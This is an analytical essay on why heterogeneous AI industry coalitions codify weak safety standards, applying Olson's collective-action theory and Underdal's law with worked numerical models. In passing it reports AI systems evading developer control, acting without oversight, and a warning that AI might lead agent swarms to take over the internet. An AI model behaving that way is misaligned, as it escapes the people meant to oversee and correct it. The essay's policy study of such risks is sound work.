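# Why heterogeneous industry coalitions codify weak AI safety standards

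## Who writes AI safety standards together, and what counts as weak

AI safety standards are written rules for how companies test, secure, release and monitor artificial intelligence systems. Governments write some of them. Companies write many others jointly, in trade associations, technical consortia, standards bodies and public pledges. An industry coalition is any group of companies that writes common rules or positions. It codifies a practice by putting it into a common text that it expects its members to follow. Critics often complain that these texts require little. One explanation is that the members have too little in common. A coalition may include a company that trains some of the most capable models in the world, another that sells chips and another that delivers restaurant meals, and a rule they all accept may place little burden on any of them.

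The standards matter to people outside the coalitions because legislators rely on them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. Each developer must describe, among other things, how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so if those practices are weak, it has little to incorporate.

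### Frontier models and the harms at issue

The rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by large developers, uses a working definition under which a general-purpose model is a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A model therefore remains a frontier model until another at least as good has been widely deployed for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, uses nearly the same test but applies it to whole systems as well as the models inside them.

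Legislators have tended to set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, counting later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*. These thresholds are convenient but are becoming less reliable. According to Ansari, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length when in use. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) pointed out that this is awkward for any agreement that relies on measuring computing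 power. Capability is the better test, so "frontier developer" here means a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability of the day, whatever their operation count.

The California statute also sets a minimum size for the harms. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, or evade the control of its developer or user.

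The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the evidence up to December 2025, reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Loss of control, where a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, still seemed beyond the systems of the time. That last judgement soon looked dated, because by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The same month the company announced that it had blocked accounts whose use of its models could have supported work on biological weapons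 (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*).

### Kinds of coalition

A trade association is a standing body that companies pay to pursue a common interest. The Frontier Model Forum is legally a trade association, though it does no lobbying, and its board is made up of representatives of its member firms. Its membership is unusually narrow because it admits only companies with the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. In 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A frontier-developer forum is a coalition whose members are all, or almost all, frontier developers.

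A consortium forms around a technical task and admits organizations that can use the result. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes the Safe AI Agent Consortium, which is drafting guidelines for AI systems that act on their own. Its core members include Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but also DoorDash, PayPal, Oracle and Stanford University. In groups like this, working groups usually settle a text by rough agreement, and sometimes a steering committee can vote if they can't agree.

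Formal standards bodies have stricter procedures. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside organisations. Companies supply many of the experts who draft standards, but national standards bodies vote on them. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating national members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it.

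A joint pledge may have no organisation behind it. Twenty companies, including OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, have signed the commitments from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Each company can refuse to sign, so any company whose name the organisers badly want has some influence over the wording. In China, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised companies to sign a separate safety commitment, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

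A self-regulatory body writes rules for its industry and can punish those who break them. The usual American example is FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a similar body for AI, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on September 15, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The plan covers testing before release, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, but Stan (2026) reported later that month in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet set out the body's enforcement powers.

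Memberships overlap considerably. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the agent consortium, and all three also signed in Seoul. This overlap helps researchers study whether membership matters, because they can compare how the same company behaves in different groups.

### Exposure and the cost of complying

Exposure is how much a company stands to lose if frontier AI causes serious harm. A court may hold the company liable for the damage. Customers, investors or staff may lose trust in it and leave. A disaster could also lead to laws that restrict its business.

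Liability mostly follows a company's own products, whereas distrust and new laws can also affect companies that did nothing wrong. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of this when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. The filing's "risk factors", which take up 93 of its 335 pages, include a safety incident at any frontier developer, which could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses" even if Anthropic's own models caused no harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A company in that position has a reason to want its competitors to be careful too.

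Following a rule can take staff time, postpone releases and reduce sales. These burdens are separate from a company's exposure, and high exposure does not make them small. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the same filing, concluded that Anthropic would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. A month later, the company on its own paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported. Development can continue during a release pause, so the two accounts may both be right.

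The table compares four types of company. Its entries are inferences from how each one makes money, not measurements.

| Company | Liability | Damage to trust | Prospect of regulation | Cost of a rule on testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (Anthropic) | Direct | High, since it sells the model under its own name | High, since new statutes aim at it | High if releases must wait, lower if it already runs the tests |
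| Open-weight developer | Disputable, since others alter and run the model | Moderate | High, since a law could forbid the release of weights | High, since it cannot correct a mistake after release |
| Chip supplier (Nvidia) | Remote | Low | Indirect: limits on training would cut demand | None directly; lost sales if training slows |
| Application builder (DoorDash) | For its own product | Moderate, since it can switch models | Indirect: models might cost more or arrive later | Small, unless the rule also covers those who deploy models |

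An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody monitors them. If a coalition proposed that members watch for misuse and cut off offenders, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers could comply at some expense, but an open-weight developer would find it nearly impossible, however worried it was about the harm. The types in the table also overlap, since Meta has released open-weight models and belongs to the Forum.

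A coalition is heterogeneous if its members differ in exposure, compliance costs, or business model. A forum of frontier developers is also somewhat heterogeneous. Google, unlike Anthropic, has a large advertising business to fall back on if its AI models lose the public's trust.

### A yardstick for stringency

Stringency is how much a text demands. Existing scorecards mostly grade companies one at a time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, gave the Canadian developer Cohere 25% on sharing information with peers and government, because its framework listed several outside groups but did not specifically include authorities. Coalition texts need a scale that also accounts for what members were doing anyway. The scale below gives 0 to 2 points for each of five features, for a maximum of 10. It was created for this reference and relies on judgement,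 so a one-point difference between two texts means very little.

| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific act | An aim only | A kind of act, with the manner left to the member | An act that an outsider could see done or left undone |
| Trigger | None | A condition that each member interprets for itself | A fixed date, event or measured threshold |
| Cost beyond what the least exposed member already does | None | Some extra work | A real delay, expense or restriction |
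| Outside checking | None | The member publishes its own account or picks the checker | An independent party with access checks |
| Consequence for breach | None | Bad publicity or loss of membership | A fine, or a bar on release |

The comparison in the cost row is with the least exposed member to whom the clause applies. For a rule about training frontier models, this leaves out application builders that train none, because the rule costs them nothing.

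This hypothetical clause scores 1 out of 10: "Members will take appropriate steps to assess serious risks from advanced AI and will share lessons where feasible." It earns the point for naming a kind of act, assessment. It has no trigger for an assessment, no one to check it and no penalty for skipping it, and almost any company could claim to comply already.

A second standard might read: "Before giving customers access to a model that scores above 60% on the coalition's biological-weapons test, a member will give an assessor appointed by the coalition 30 days to examine it. A member that releases the model without this examination loses its membership for two years." This standard earns eight points because an outsider can tell whether the examination happened, the threshold is a number, a month's delay is a real burden, and the member does not choose the assessor. Expulsion adds only one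 point, for a total of 9, because leaving a voluntary club may do a company little harm.

Thresholds like that 60% are hard to agree on even among companies that want them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss to set limits. One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems. A low score for a trigger can therefore reflect technical difficulty as well as reluctance.

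The scale also measures only what is written, not what companies do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. A company may also do more than any coalition asks of it.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that the more a coalition's members differ in their exposure to risk, the weaker its standards will be. The least exposed members see no reason to take on the burden of protection they hardly need, and the others settle for what those members will accept. This reasoning draws heavily on the work of the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why groups with a shared interest often fail to act on it. If the hypothesis is right, frontier-developer forums should write stricter standards than mixed coalitions do.

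*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The signatories included OpenAI, the chip supplier Nvidia, and the software companies Adobe and Salesforce. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, with none below 66%.

This support is weaker than it seems. All 16 companies signed the same commitments, so the scores measure which companies kept them, not which would write a stricter rule. The Frontier Model Forum's members may also have been careful before they joined, because according to its *Membership* page, applicants must show that they have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release.

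Differences among members could also make standards stricter. An application builder might vote for severe rules on training, since other companies would bear the cost.

Three other explanations compete with the hypothesis. One is that narrow groups also protect themselves. Companies with the most to lose from an accident also have the most to lose from strict rules, so they may prefer rules that burden newcomers or shield their own decisions. When a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This was one company's lobbying, not a coalition's text, but a group would have the same motive.

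Outside pressure may also matter more than membership. Companies may write strict rules when they fear that a government will otherwise do it for them, and relax when the fear passes. The planned Standards Authority may be an example. Stan reported that its three founders first wanted a body under federal oversight, but went ahead without that oversight after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The plan then included less outside control, although its membership had not changed.

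Business model may matter more than exposure, and the main division may be between companies that release their model weights and companies that don't. When Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development, in late 2023, ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent. But the division was not complete, since Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum alongside Amazon in May 2024.

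Comparing one text from a broad coalition with one from a narrow group cannot settle which explanation is right, because frontier-developer forums differ from mixed coalitions in several ways at once. Their members are more exposed, regulators watch them more closely, and most of them keep their best models closed. Better evidence would come from a coalition whose membership stays fixed while the threat of regulation changes, or from a mixed coalition in which no member releases weights. Researchers could test the self-protection explanation by checking whether a narrow group is as strict about its members' releases as it is about everyone else's.

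## Olson's theory of groups and what it predicts for safety rules

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that people or firms with a common interest often will not act together to advance it, even when they all agree on what they want and how to get it. Social scientists had previously assumed that they would. Olson also concluded that groups with unequal stakes do better than groups with equal ones, which complicates the hypothesis that mixed AI coalitions write weak rules.

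### Collective goods and free riding

A collective good is a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of a group once others have it. Public trust in AI is a collective good for AI companies because a company that prevents a disaster protects its competitors' reputations as well as its own. Olson counted the achievement of any shared goal as a collective good, so his theory covers tariffs and trade unions as well as national defence.

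Olson's argument starts from a competitive market. All the firms in an industry would like a higher price, but each also gains by selling more, and when they all sell more, the price falls. A firm that cut its output alone would lose sales and hardly move the price. Olson saw the same problem in lobbying for a tariff. A small producer gets the tariff whether or not it pays dues to the lobby, and its dues are very unlikely to decide the vote. It does best by free riding, or enjoying the benefit while others bear the cost, but if every producer does this, there is no lobby.

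One objection is that organisations, unlike markets, inspire loyalty. Olson replied that nation states still have to levy taxes, even though they can draw on patriotism, a common culture and the obvious usefulness of law and order. He wrote that no major state in modern history had managed to support itself through voluntary contributions.

### Why size matters

Suppose a good costs C to provide and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. If this member pays for the good alone, it gains FV and spends C. That is worthwhile when FV is greater than C, or in other words when

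F > C/V.

Often the member can also choose how much of the good to buy. It will keep buying until its own share, F, of the value of one more unit just covers that unit's cost. The group as a whole would gain most if buying continued until the full value of one more unit equalled its cost. Since F is less than one, the member stops too early, and even a group that gets the good usually gets too little of it.

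Larger groups tend to do worse. Each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, so it is less likely that any one member, or even a few together, will gain enough to cover the cost. Larger groups also cost more to organise. Olson divided groups into three types. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to pay for the good alone, so the group will probably get it without any organisation. In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but members are few enough to notice whether the others are paying, and the group may or may not get the good. A latent group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. Olson thought such a group would get nothing unless it could reward or punish its members individually.

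He called these rewards and punishments selective incentives. The American Medical Association, for example, was a powerful lobby, but in Olson's view doctors joined largely for its journals and its help with malpractice suits. Many trade associations offered statistics, credit references and technical advice. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) adds the example of farm organisations that collected their dues out of the rebates farmers received from co-operatives. An AI coalition could similarly reserve threat reports or a certification mark for members that follow its rules, which would give the threat of expulsion more force.

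Olson's evidence on group size is only suggestive. He cited John James's finding that in one large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others averaged 14. But the bank's secretary told James that committees should be small when one expects action and large when one wants opinions. The bank had evidently chosen the size to suit the job, so the figures don't show that small size caused the action. Olson also noted that 153 of the 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. This fits his theory, but a count of existing associations leaves out the industries that never formed one. Later researchers have tested his claims about business lobbying statistically.

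AI coalitions are small by these standards. Even the Seoul signatories are few enough that each can notice what the others do. AI coalitions are therefore either privileged or intermediate groups, and which one depends heavily on how unequal their members' stakes are.

### A shared safety test

Suppose six firms could all use a test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. The test costs 10 to develop and is worth 30 to the six firms together. If their stakes are equal, each gains 5, and no firm will spend 10 to gain 5. In the formula, each firm's fraction is one sixth, and it would need to be more than one third.

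This is an intermediate group. Any three of the firms could split the cost, pay 3.33 each and come out 1.67 ahead, but every firm would prefer to be one of the three that pay nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* observes that a subgroup like this has a collective action problem of its own, and that it would harm itself if it punished the free riders by refusing to provide the good. In 1965 Olson considered the outcome in such groups indeterminate. He was more hopeful in a later dictionary entry, where he wrote that a sufficiently small group will normally get what it wants if it has time to bargain.

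Now suppose that one firm has 40% of the total stake and the other five have 12% each. The large firm gains 12 from the test, so it pays the full cost of 10 itself and is 2 better off. The others gain 3.6 each without paying. The test's cost and total value haven't changed, but the group is now privileged because the stakes are unequal.

Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. He meant only that the member with the largest stake bears more than its share of the cost, and he thought this might explain why large countries pay so much of the bill for NATO and the United Nations. He doubted that a large member could credibly threaten to withhold the good unless the others contributed. In this case, the large firm would lose its own gain of 2 if it cancelled the test.

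The group still gets less than it should. Suppose an extra module for the test costs 4 and is worth 8 to the six firms together. The large firm's share of that benefit is only 3.2, so it won't pay for the module, and the group misses a net gain of 4.

American sugar growing resembles the unequal case. *Collective Action*, a set of lecture slides from the University of California San Diego, used it to illustrate privileged groups. The United States had about 13,000 sugar farmers, but 17 large plantations in Florida produced more than half the sugar. If government price supports were worth $2.5 billion to growers, the 17 plantations gained an average of about $73.5 million each, which gave them a strong reason to pay for lobbying even if the other growers contributed nothing.

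### Critical mass and the dispute over size

Later theorists emphasized inequality more than Olson had. The political theorist Russell Hardin described an industrialist who was willing to give $27,000 in campaign contributions to win a tax change worth $15 million to him, even though other people stood to gain $150 million from it. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) repeated his example in *A Theory of the Critical Mass* and added a hypothetical one. A thousand homeowners will each lose $20,000 if the local school closes, and a lawyer can keep it open for $100,000. No ordinary owner would pay that much alone, but a developer with 50 unsold houses in the neighbourhood would lose $1 million and so would gladly hire the lawyer for everyone.

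A critical mass is a small part of a group that contributes a great deal while most of the others do little or nothing. Its members are by definition unusual, so whether one forms depends on how far the group's keenest and richest members are from the average. Oliver and colleagues concluded that collective action is especially likely when the members who care most also have the most resources. Frontier developers may fit this description well, since they are highly exposed and already have the staff and computing power to build safety tests.

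Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that Olson's claim about size holds only if the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. In their example, half the staff of a university department want to use a computer at any one time, and every terminal must be open to all. A department of ten therefore needs five terminals, and a department of 100 needs 50. A $500 terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access in the small department but only a hundredth in the large one. For the purchase to be worthwhile, the buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and more than $50,000 in the large one.

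Many collective goods, though, cost about the same however many people benefit, as with building a bridge or lobbying for a law. Economists call this jointness of supply. A potential contributor to such a good can ignore the size of the group, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who will pay. If one person in 100 is willing to buy the good for everyone, the chance that a group of n people contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% for a group of ten, about 63% for a group of 100 and nearly certain for a group of 1,000.

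Oliver and Marwell also showed that a larger group may need fewer contributors. In their example, the users of a computer centre want a $125 software package and would give $5 each on average. If each would give exactly $5, it takes 25 of them. If a few would give much more than the rest, the minimum is 15 contributors in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000.

Olson had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he conceded that a large group might get a little of a very cheap good if its cost stayed the same as people joined. He thought the case trivial in practice, and added that each new member would raise the ideal amount of the good without giving the original provider a reason to supply more. So the critics are right that a larger group may be more likely to get some of the good, but Olson may still be right that it will fall further short of the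 ideal amount.

In Olson's account, dividing a fixed value of 30 among more firms makes each firm's share smaller. But the total value of a safety test need not be fixed. If DoorDash joins a coalition and uses a test that Anthropic has built, the test is worth no less to Anthropic, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. A broad membership should therefore do little harm to the supply of tests or published research. Olson's preference for small groups applies more strongly to threat information, because details of how to get around a model's safeguards become more dangerous as more people see them.

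### Goods one member can supply and rules all must obey

This is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. If differences in exposure make a coalition more likely to get a safety test, they can't be a general reason for coalitions to fail.

The difficulty largely disappears if we separate goods that one member can supply for everyone from rules that each member must follow at its own expense. Research, test suites and reports of new threats are shared goods, so a highly exposed firm can pay for them and give them away. But it cannot delay another firm's release or secure another firm's servers.

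The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises John Stuart Mill's 19th-century description of the problem with rules. Mill supposed that all workers would be better off with a nine-hour day than a ten-hour one, but that each would gain by working the tenth hour if most of the others stopped at nine. A generous worker could not solve this by taking more time off. Mill concluded that the law would have to forbid the extra hour.

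Suppose the same six firms consider a rule that each must wait a month before releasing a new model, so that outsiders can test it. Waiting costs a firm 4. Each firm that waits makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 6 to the group. If all six wait, the benefit is 36 and the cost is 24, a net gain of 12 for the group. The table shows what each firm gains or loses under three divisions of the stakes.

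| Division of the stakes | Gain from waiting alone | Gain if all six wait |
|---|---|---|
| Six equal firms | −3 each | 2 each |
| One firm with 40%, five with 12% | −1.6 for the large firm, −3.28 for the others | 10.4 for the large firm, 0.32 for the others |
| One firm with 50%, five with 10% | −1 for the large firm, −3.4 for the others | 14 for the large firm, −0.4 for the others |

No firm waits voluntarily in any of the three cases, so inequality no longer solves the problem. It also reduces support for a rule that makes everyone wait. Six equal firms would all be better off under such a rule. When one firm has a 40% stake and the other five have 12% each, the five are nearly indifferent, and when the stakes are 50% and 10%, the five would rather have no rule. The large firm could try paying the others to wait, but in the 40% case another firm would want at least 3.28, more than the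 2.4 its waiting is worth to the large firm.

Olson's theory explains little about the last row. He assumed that the members of a group all want the good and disagree only about who should pay for it. A firm that would be worse off even if everybody obeyed a rule is therefore outside the group for that rule. A chip supplier that sells less when training slows may be such a firm. In Olson's theory, groups benefit from inequality in how much their members gain, but a mixed coalition may include members that lose.

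Olson came closest to the problem of rules when he distinguished inclusive groups from exclusive ones. A group is inclusive when newcomers can share the benefit without taking it from existing members, as when firms lobby for a tax cut. It is exclusive when one firm's gain is another's loss, as when firms restrict output to raise the price and any firm that doesn't takes customers from the rest. The same firms can be inclusive for one purpose and exclusive for another. For example, six AI developers that share a test have no reason to keep a seventh from using it, but if they agree to delay their releases, a seventh that doesn't delay may win their customers.

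Olson argued that an exclusive group usually needs every firm in the market to take part, which gives any single firm great power to hold out for better terms. This fits Anthropic's reported position that it would slow development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Olson allowed an exception where a firm's costs rise steeply as it expands. For example, a developer short of computing power could not take on all its rivals' customers at once, so an agreement might survive without that developer.

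Some safety rules also achieve little until almost everyone obeys them. Oliver and colleagues compared two neighbourhoods that want the city to mend a pothole. In a well-connected neighbourhood, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, and later calls add less and less. In a poor one, 20 calls give a 1% chance, 40 give 10% and 60 give 90%. Threat reports probably resemble the first case, since the first report of a new attack provides most of the benefit. Rules on securing models may resemble the second, because thieves can target whichever developer has the worst security. Oliver and colleagues thought contracts worked best in cases like the second, since each party can commit on condition that the others do too.

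The two kinds of co-operation can help each other. If preparing tests accounts for half the cost of waiting a month, and the most exposed firm supplies those tests free, the cost to each of the others falls from 4 to 2. In the last row of the table, the five less exposed firms would then gain 1.6 each from a rule that everyone obeyed, so they would have a reason to support it, though they would still be tempted to break it.

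Olson's theory therefore predicts that a coalition with a few highly exposed members will provide a fair amount of research, tests and threat information, though less than would be best for the group. It doesn't predict that the coalition will write strict rules. A coalition could publish excellent tests and still have a code that scores 1 out of 10 for stringency, because it can publish a test without requiring members to pass it.

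The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can free ride when a group votes on whether everyone must contribute, because the result binds every member. The members then have to agree on terms, and their differences affect what they will accept. Oliver's *Formal Models of Collective Action* (1993) separates models of how individual contributions add up from models of how people with different interests reach a collective decision. Olson's theory is mainly about contributions, but the content of a safety rule is a collective decision.

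## How the need for consent turns differences into weak rules

When an agreement needs everyone's consent, the party that wants it least decides how far it goes. The political scientist Arild Underdal made this argument in a 1980 book on how governments manage north-east Atlantic fisheries, and it became known as the law of the least ambitious programme. He was writing about states, which nobody can force to sign a treaty. Companies in an AI coalition are in much the same position, since each can refuse to sign a pledge or leave an association.

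### Underdal's law and its conditions

Underdal concluded that collective action would stop at "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) explains that this conclusion assumes that decisions need unanimity or consensus, that each party judges a proposal only by its effects on itself, and that each party goes back to deciding alone if the talks fail.

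Underdal also limited the law to cases where the parties can't set up rules without the agreement of every significant party, and where they judge a proposal only on its own merits. The second condition excludes trades, which real negotiators make all the time. In the 1980s the members of what is now the European Union negotiated a directive on pollution from large power plants, and any of them could have blocked it. Britain wanted the weakest rules, but the other governments compensated its allies until it stood alone, and then it gave way. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments and political pressure could move a reluctant party, but he thought the burden of proof usually fell on whoever wanted new rules.

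In 1998 he added that only pivotal parties, those the agreement can't do without, have a veto in practice. Hovi and Sprinz observed that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force after the United States had rejected it. Similarly, a rule about training frontier models would be almost as effective without DoorDash, but far less effective without OpenAI. If the members of a mixed coalition weaken such a rule to keep DoorDash, they have chosen to treat the company as pivotal, perhaps because a long list of signatories impresses legislators.

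A coalition's written procedures may also fail to show who has a veto, because members often seek consensus even when they could outvote a colleague. Hovi and Sprinz reprinted figures from a database of international environmental agreements showing that the formal rules required unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but the parties decided that way in practice in 79%.

### Seven firms and one standard

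Suppose seven firms are negotiating a single standard that will apply to them all. Its stringency is s, which can be any number from zero upwards and is not a score on the ten-point scale. Each firm gains

bs − s²/2,

where b measures its exposure. The term bs is the benefit of protection and s²/2 is the cost of complying, which rises faster and faster as the standard gets stricter. Three of the firms are highly exposed, with b equal to 8. The others have values of 3, 2, 2 and 1.

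A firm most prefers a standard s equal to b. Above 2b, the cost exceeds the benefit, and the firm would rather have no standard. So the least exposed firm most prefers a standard of 1 and refuses anything above 2. If all seven firms must consent, and one refusal means no standard, the strictest standard they can agree on is 2. The three highly exposed firms would much prefer 8, but they sign anyway because each gains 14 from a standard of 2.

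The actual text might be weaker still. All seven firms prefer any standard between 1 and 2 to having none, and where they settle depends on how they bargain. The order of voting can decide the outcome. Suppose the firms vote on two drafts, one at 1 and the other at 1.5. If the stricter draft comes first, the least exposed firm vetoes it, knowing that the others will then accept 1. If the weaker draft comes first, the exposed firms can veto it and expect 1.5 to pass. Hovi and Sprinz used a similar example to show that the less ambitious of two proposals doesn't always win under unanimity.

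The hypothesis is better stated in terms of the least willing member whose consent the group needs than in terms of variety as such. Spreading the same total exposure unevenly does weaken the text. If all seven firms had the group's average exposure of about 4.6, they would agree on a standard of 4.6, but with their actual exposures the ceiling is 2. Not every increase in variety has this effect, however. An eighth firm with an exposure of 20 would make the group more heterogeneous and leave the ceiling at 2, while one with an exposure of 0.5 would lower it to 1. A group can also write a weak standard without any variety, since seven identical firms with an exposure of 1 would agree on a standard of 1.

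A more exposed firm can be that member if its costs are high enough. For example, a firm with an exposure of 8 and costs 16 times those of the others gains 8s − 8s², so it refuses any standard above 1. An open-weight developer might be in this position if the standard required it to cut off users who misuse its model. A chip supplier that loses sales when training slows could have a negative b, in which case it would veto any positive standard on training.

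### Voting, coverage and threats

If the coalition needs only a simple majority rather than unanimity, and any firm may propose amendments, the median firm gets its preferred standard of 3. Four firms would vote against lowering the standard from 3, and four would vote against raising it. The least exposed firm is then 1.5 worse off than with no standard, so it may leave the coalition.

The voting thresholds of the International Organization for Standardization fall between these two. Its voters are national bodies, not firms, but if the seven firms voted under its thresholds, it would take two opponents to block a standard, since two sevenths of the votes is more than a quarter. The ceiling would then be 4, the most that the firms with an exposure of 2 would accept.

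A change in the decision rule can produce a stricter agreement with the same members. European talks on catalytic converters stalled over small cars in the late 1980s, when every government had a veto. After the governments moved to majority voting, they agreed on an ambitious standard, though Hovi and Sprinz noted that other factors also helped.

Now suppose the three most exposed firms leave and write their own standard, with a stringency of 8. If total safety is stringency multiplied by the share of risk covered, the seven firms together produce 2 × 1 = 2, and the three produce 8 times their share. The public is therefore safer with the smaller group's standard if those three firms account for more than 25% of the risk. The table compares the group of three with several versions of the group of seven.

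| How the seven firms decide | Their standard | Share of risk above which the three do better alone |
|---|---|---|
| All must consent | At most 2 | 25% |
| Simple majority, with free amendment | 3 | 37.5% |
| ISO thresholds | At most 4 | 50% |
| All must consent, and failure costs each firm 4 | At most 4 | 50% |

The last row adds the threat that government will regulate if the talks fail, in which case each firm loses 4. The least exposed firm will now accept any standard up to 4, the point at which complying also loses it 4. The ceiling doubles even though the members and their exposure are unchanged. It is therefore risky to attribute a strict standard to a coalition's membership without checking what its members feared would happen if the talks failed.

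The result depends on the threat reaching every firm. If the three exposed firms would each lose 4 from failure and the others would lose nothing, the ceiling stays at 2, because the least exposed firm has no new reason to accept a higher standard. The prospect of more laws like California's statute on the largest models should make a frontier-developer forum stricter, but it gives an application builder in a mixed coalition little reason to accept stricter rules. Threats also become less effective as the standard rises. For all seven firms to accept a standard of 8, the least exposed firm would have to lose 24 from failure.

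A coalition can also reach a stricter standard by paying the reluctant firms to accept it. At a standard of 4 instead of 2, each of the three exposed firms gains an extra 10. The least exposed firm loses 4, the two next-least exposed firms lose 2 each, and the firm with an exposure of 3 does equally well either way. Compensation would therefore cost 8 and produce gains of 30. Any one of the exposed firms could pay the full 8 and still profit, which makes this a privileged group in Olson's sense. In an AI coalition, the payment might be free testing or computing time. But nobody can see a firm's true b, so offering payments gives every firm a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

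### What the model leaves out

The comparison between three firms and seven favors the three because it ignores customers who leave for a competitor with laxer rules. Because of this loss, firms that would write a very strict rule for the whole industry may write a mild one for themselves. Suppose each unit of stringency costs the three firms an extra 3 in lost business. They then choose a standard of 5 instead of 8, and must account for more than 40% of the risk to do better than the seven do under unanimity. If the loss is 6 per unit, they choose 2 and can't do better than the seven.

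In the model, the three firms also get the full benefit of their standard even when the other four ignore it. But a disaster at an outside firm could still damage their reputations and bring new laws. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to the risk covered, three firms with a share x of the risk each gain 8xs − s²/2 from a standard s, so they choose a standard of 8x. Total safety is then 8x², and the three firms must account for more than half of the risk, rather than more than a quarter, to produce more total safety than the seven-firm standard.

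How demanding that is depends on the rule. Frontier developers may well account for most of the risk that a rule on training addresses, but they account for less of the risk from how other businesses deploy AI agents.

The model also assumes that every firm follows the standard it signs, so a standard of 8 always produces conduct of 8. In practice, a strict standard without outside checks could produce less safety than a mild one that every firm follows.

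### Starting narrow and admitting others later

The breadth-depth trade-off is the claim that an agreement with more members must require less of each. On this basis, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) recommends starting with the countries that want the most cooperation and admitting others over time.

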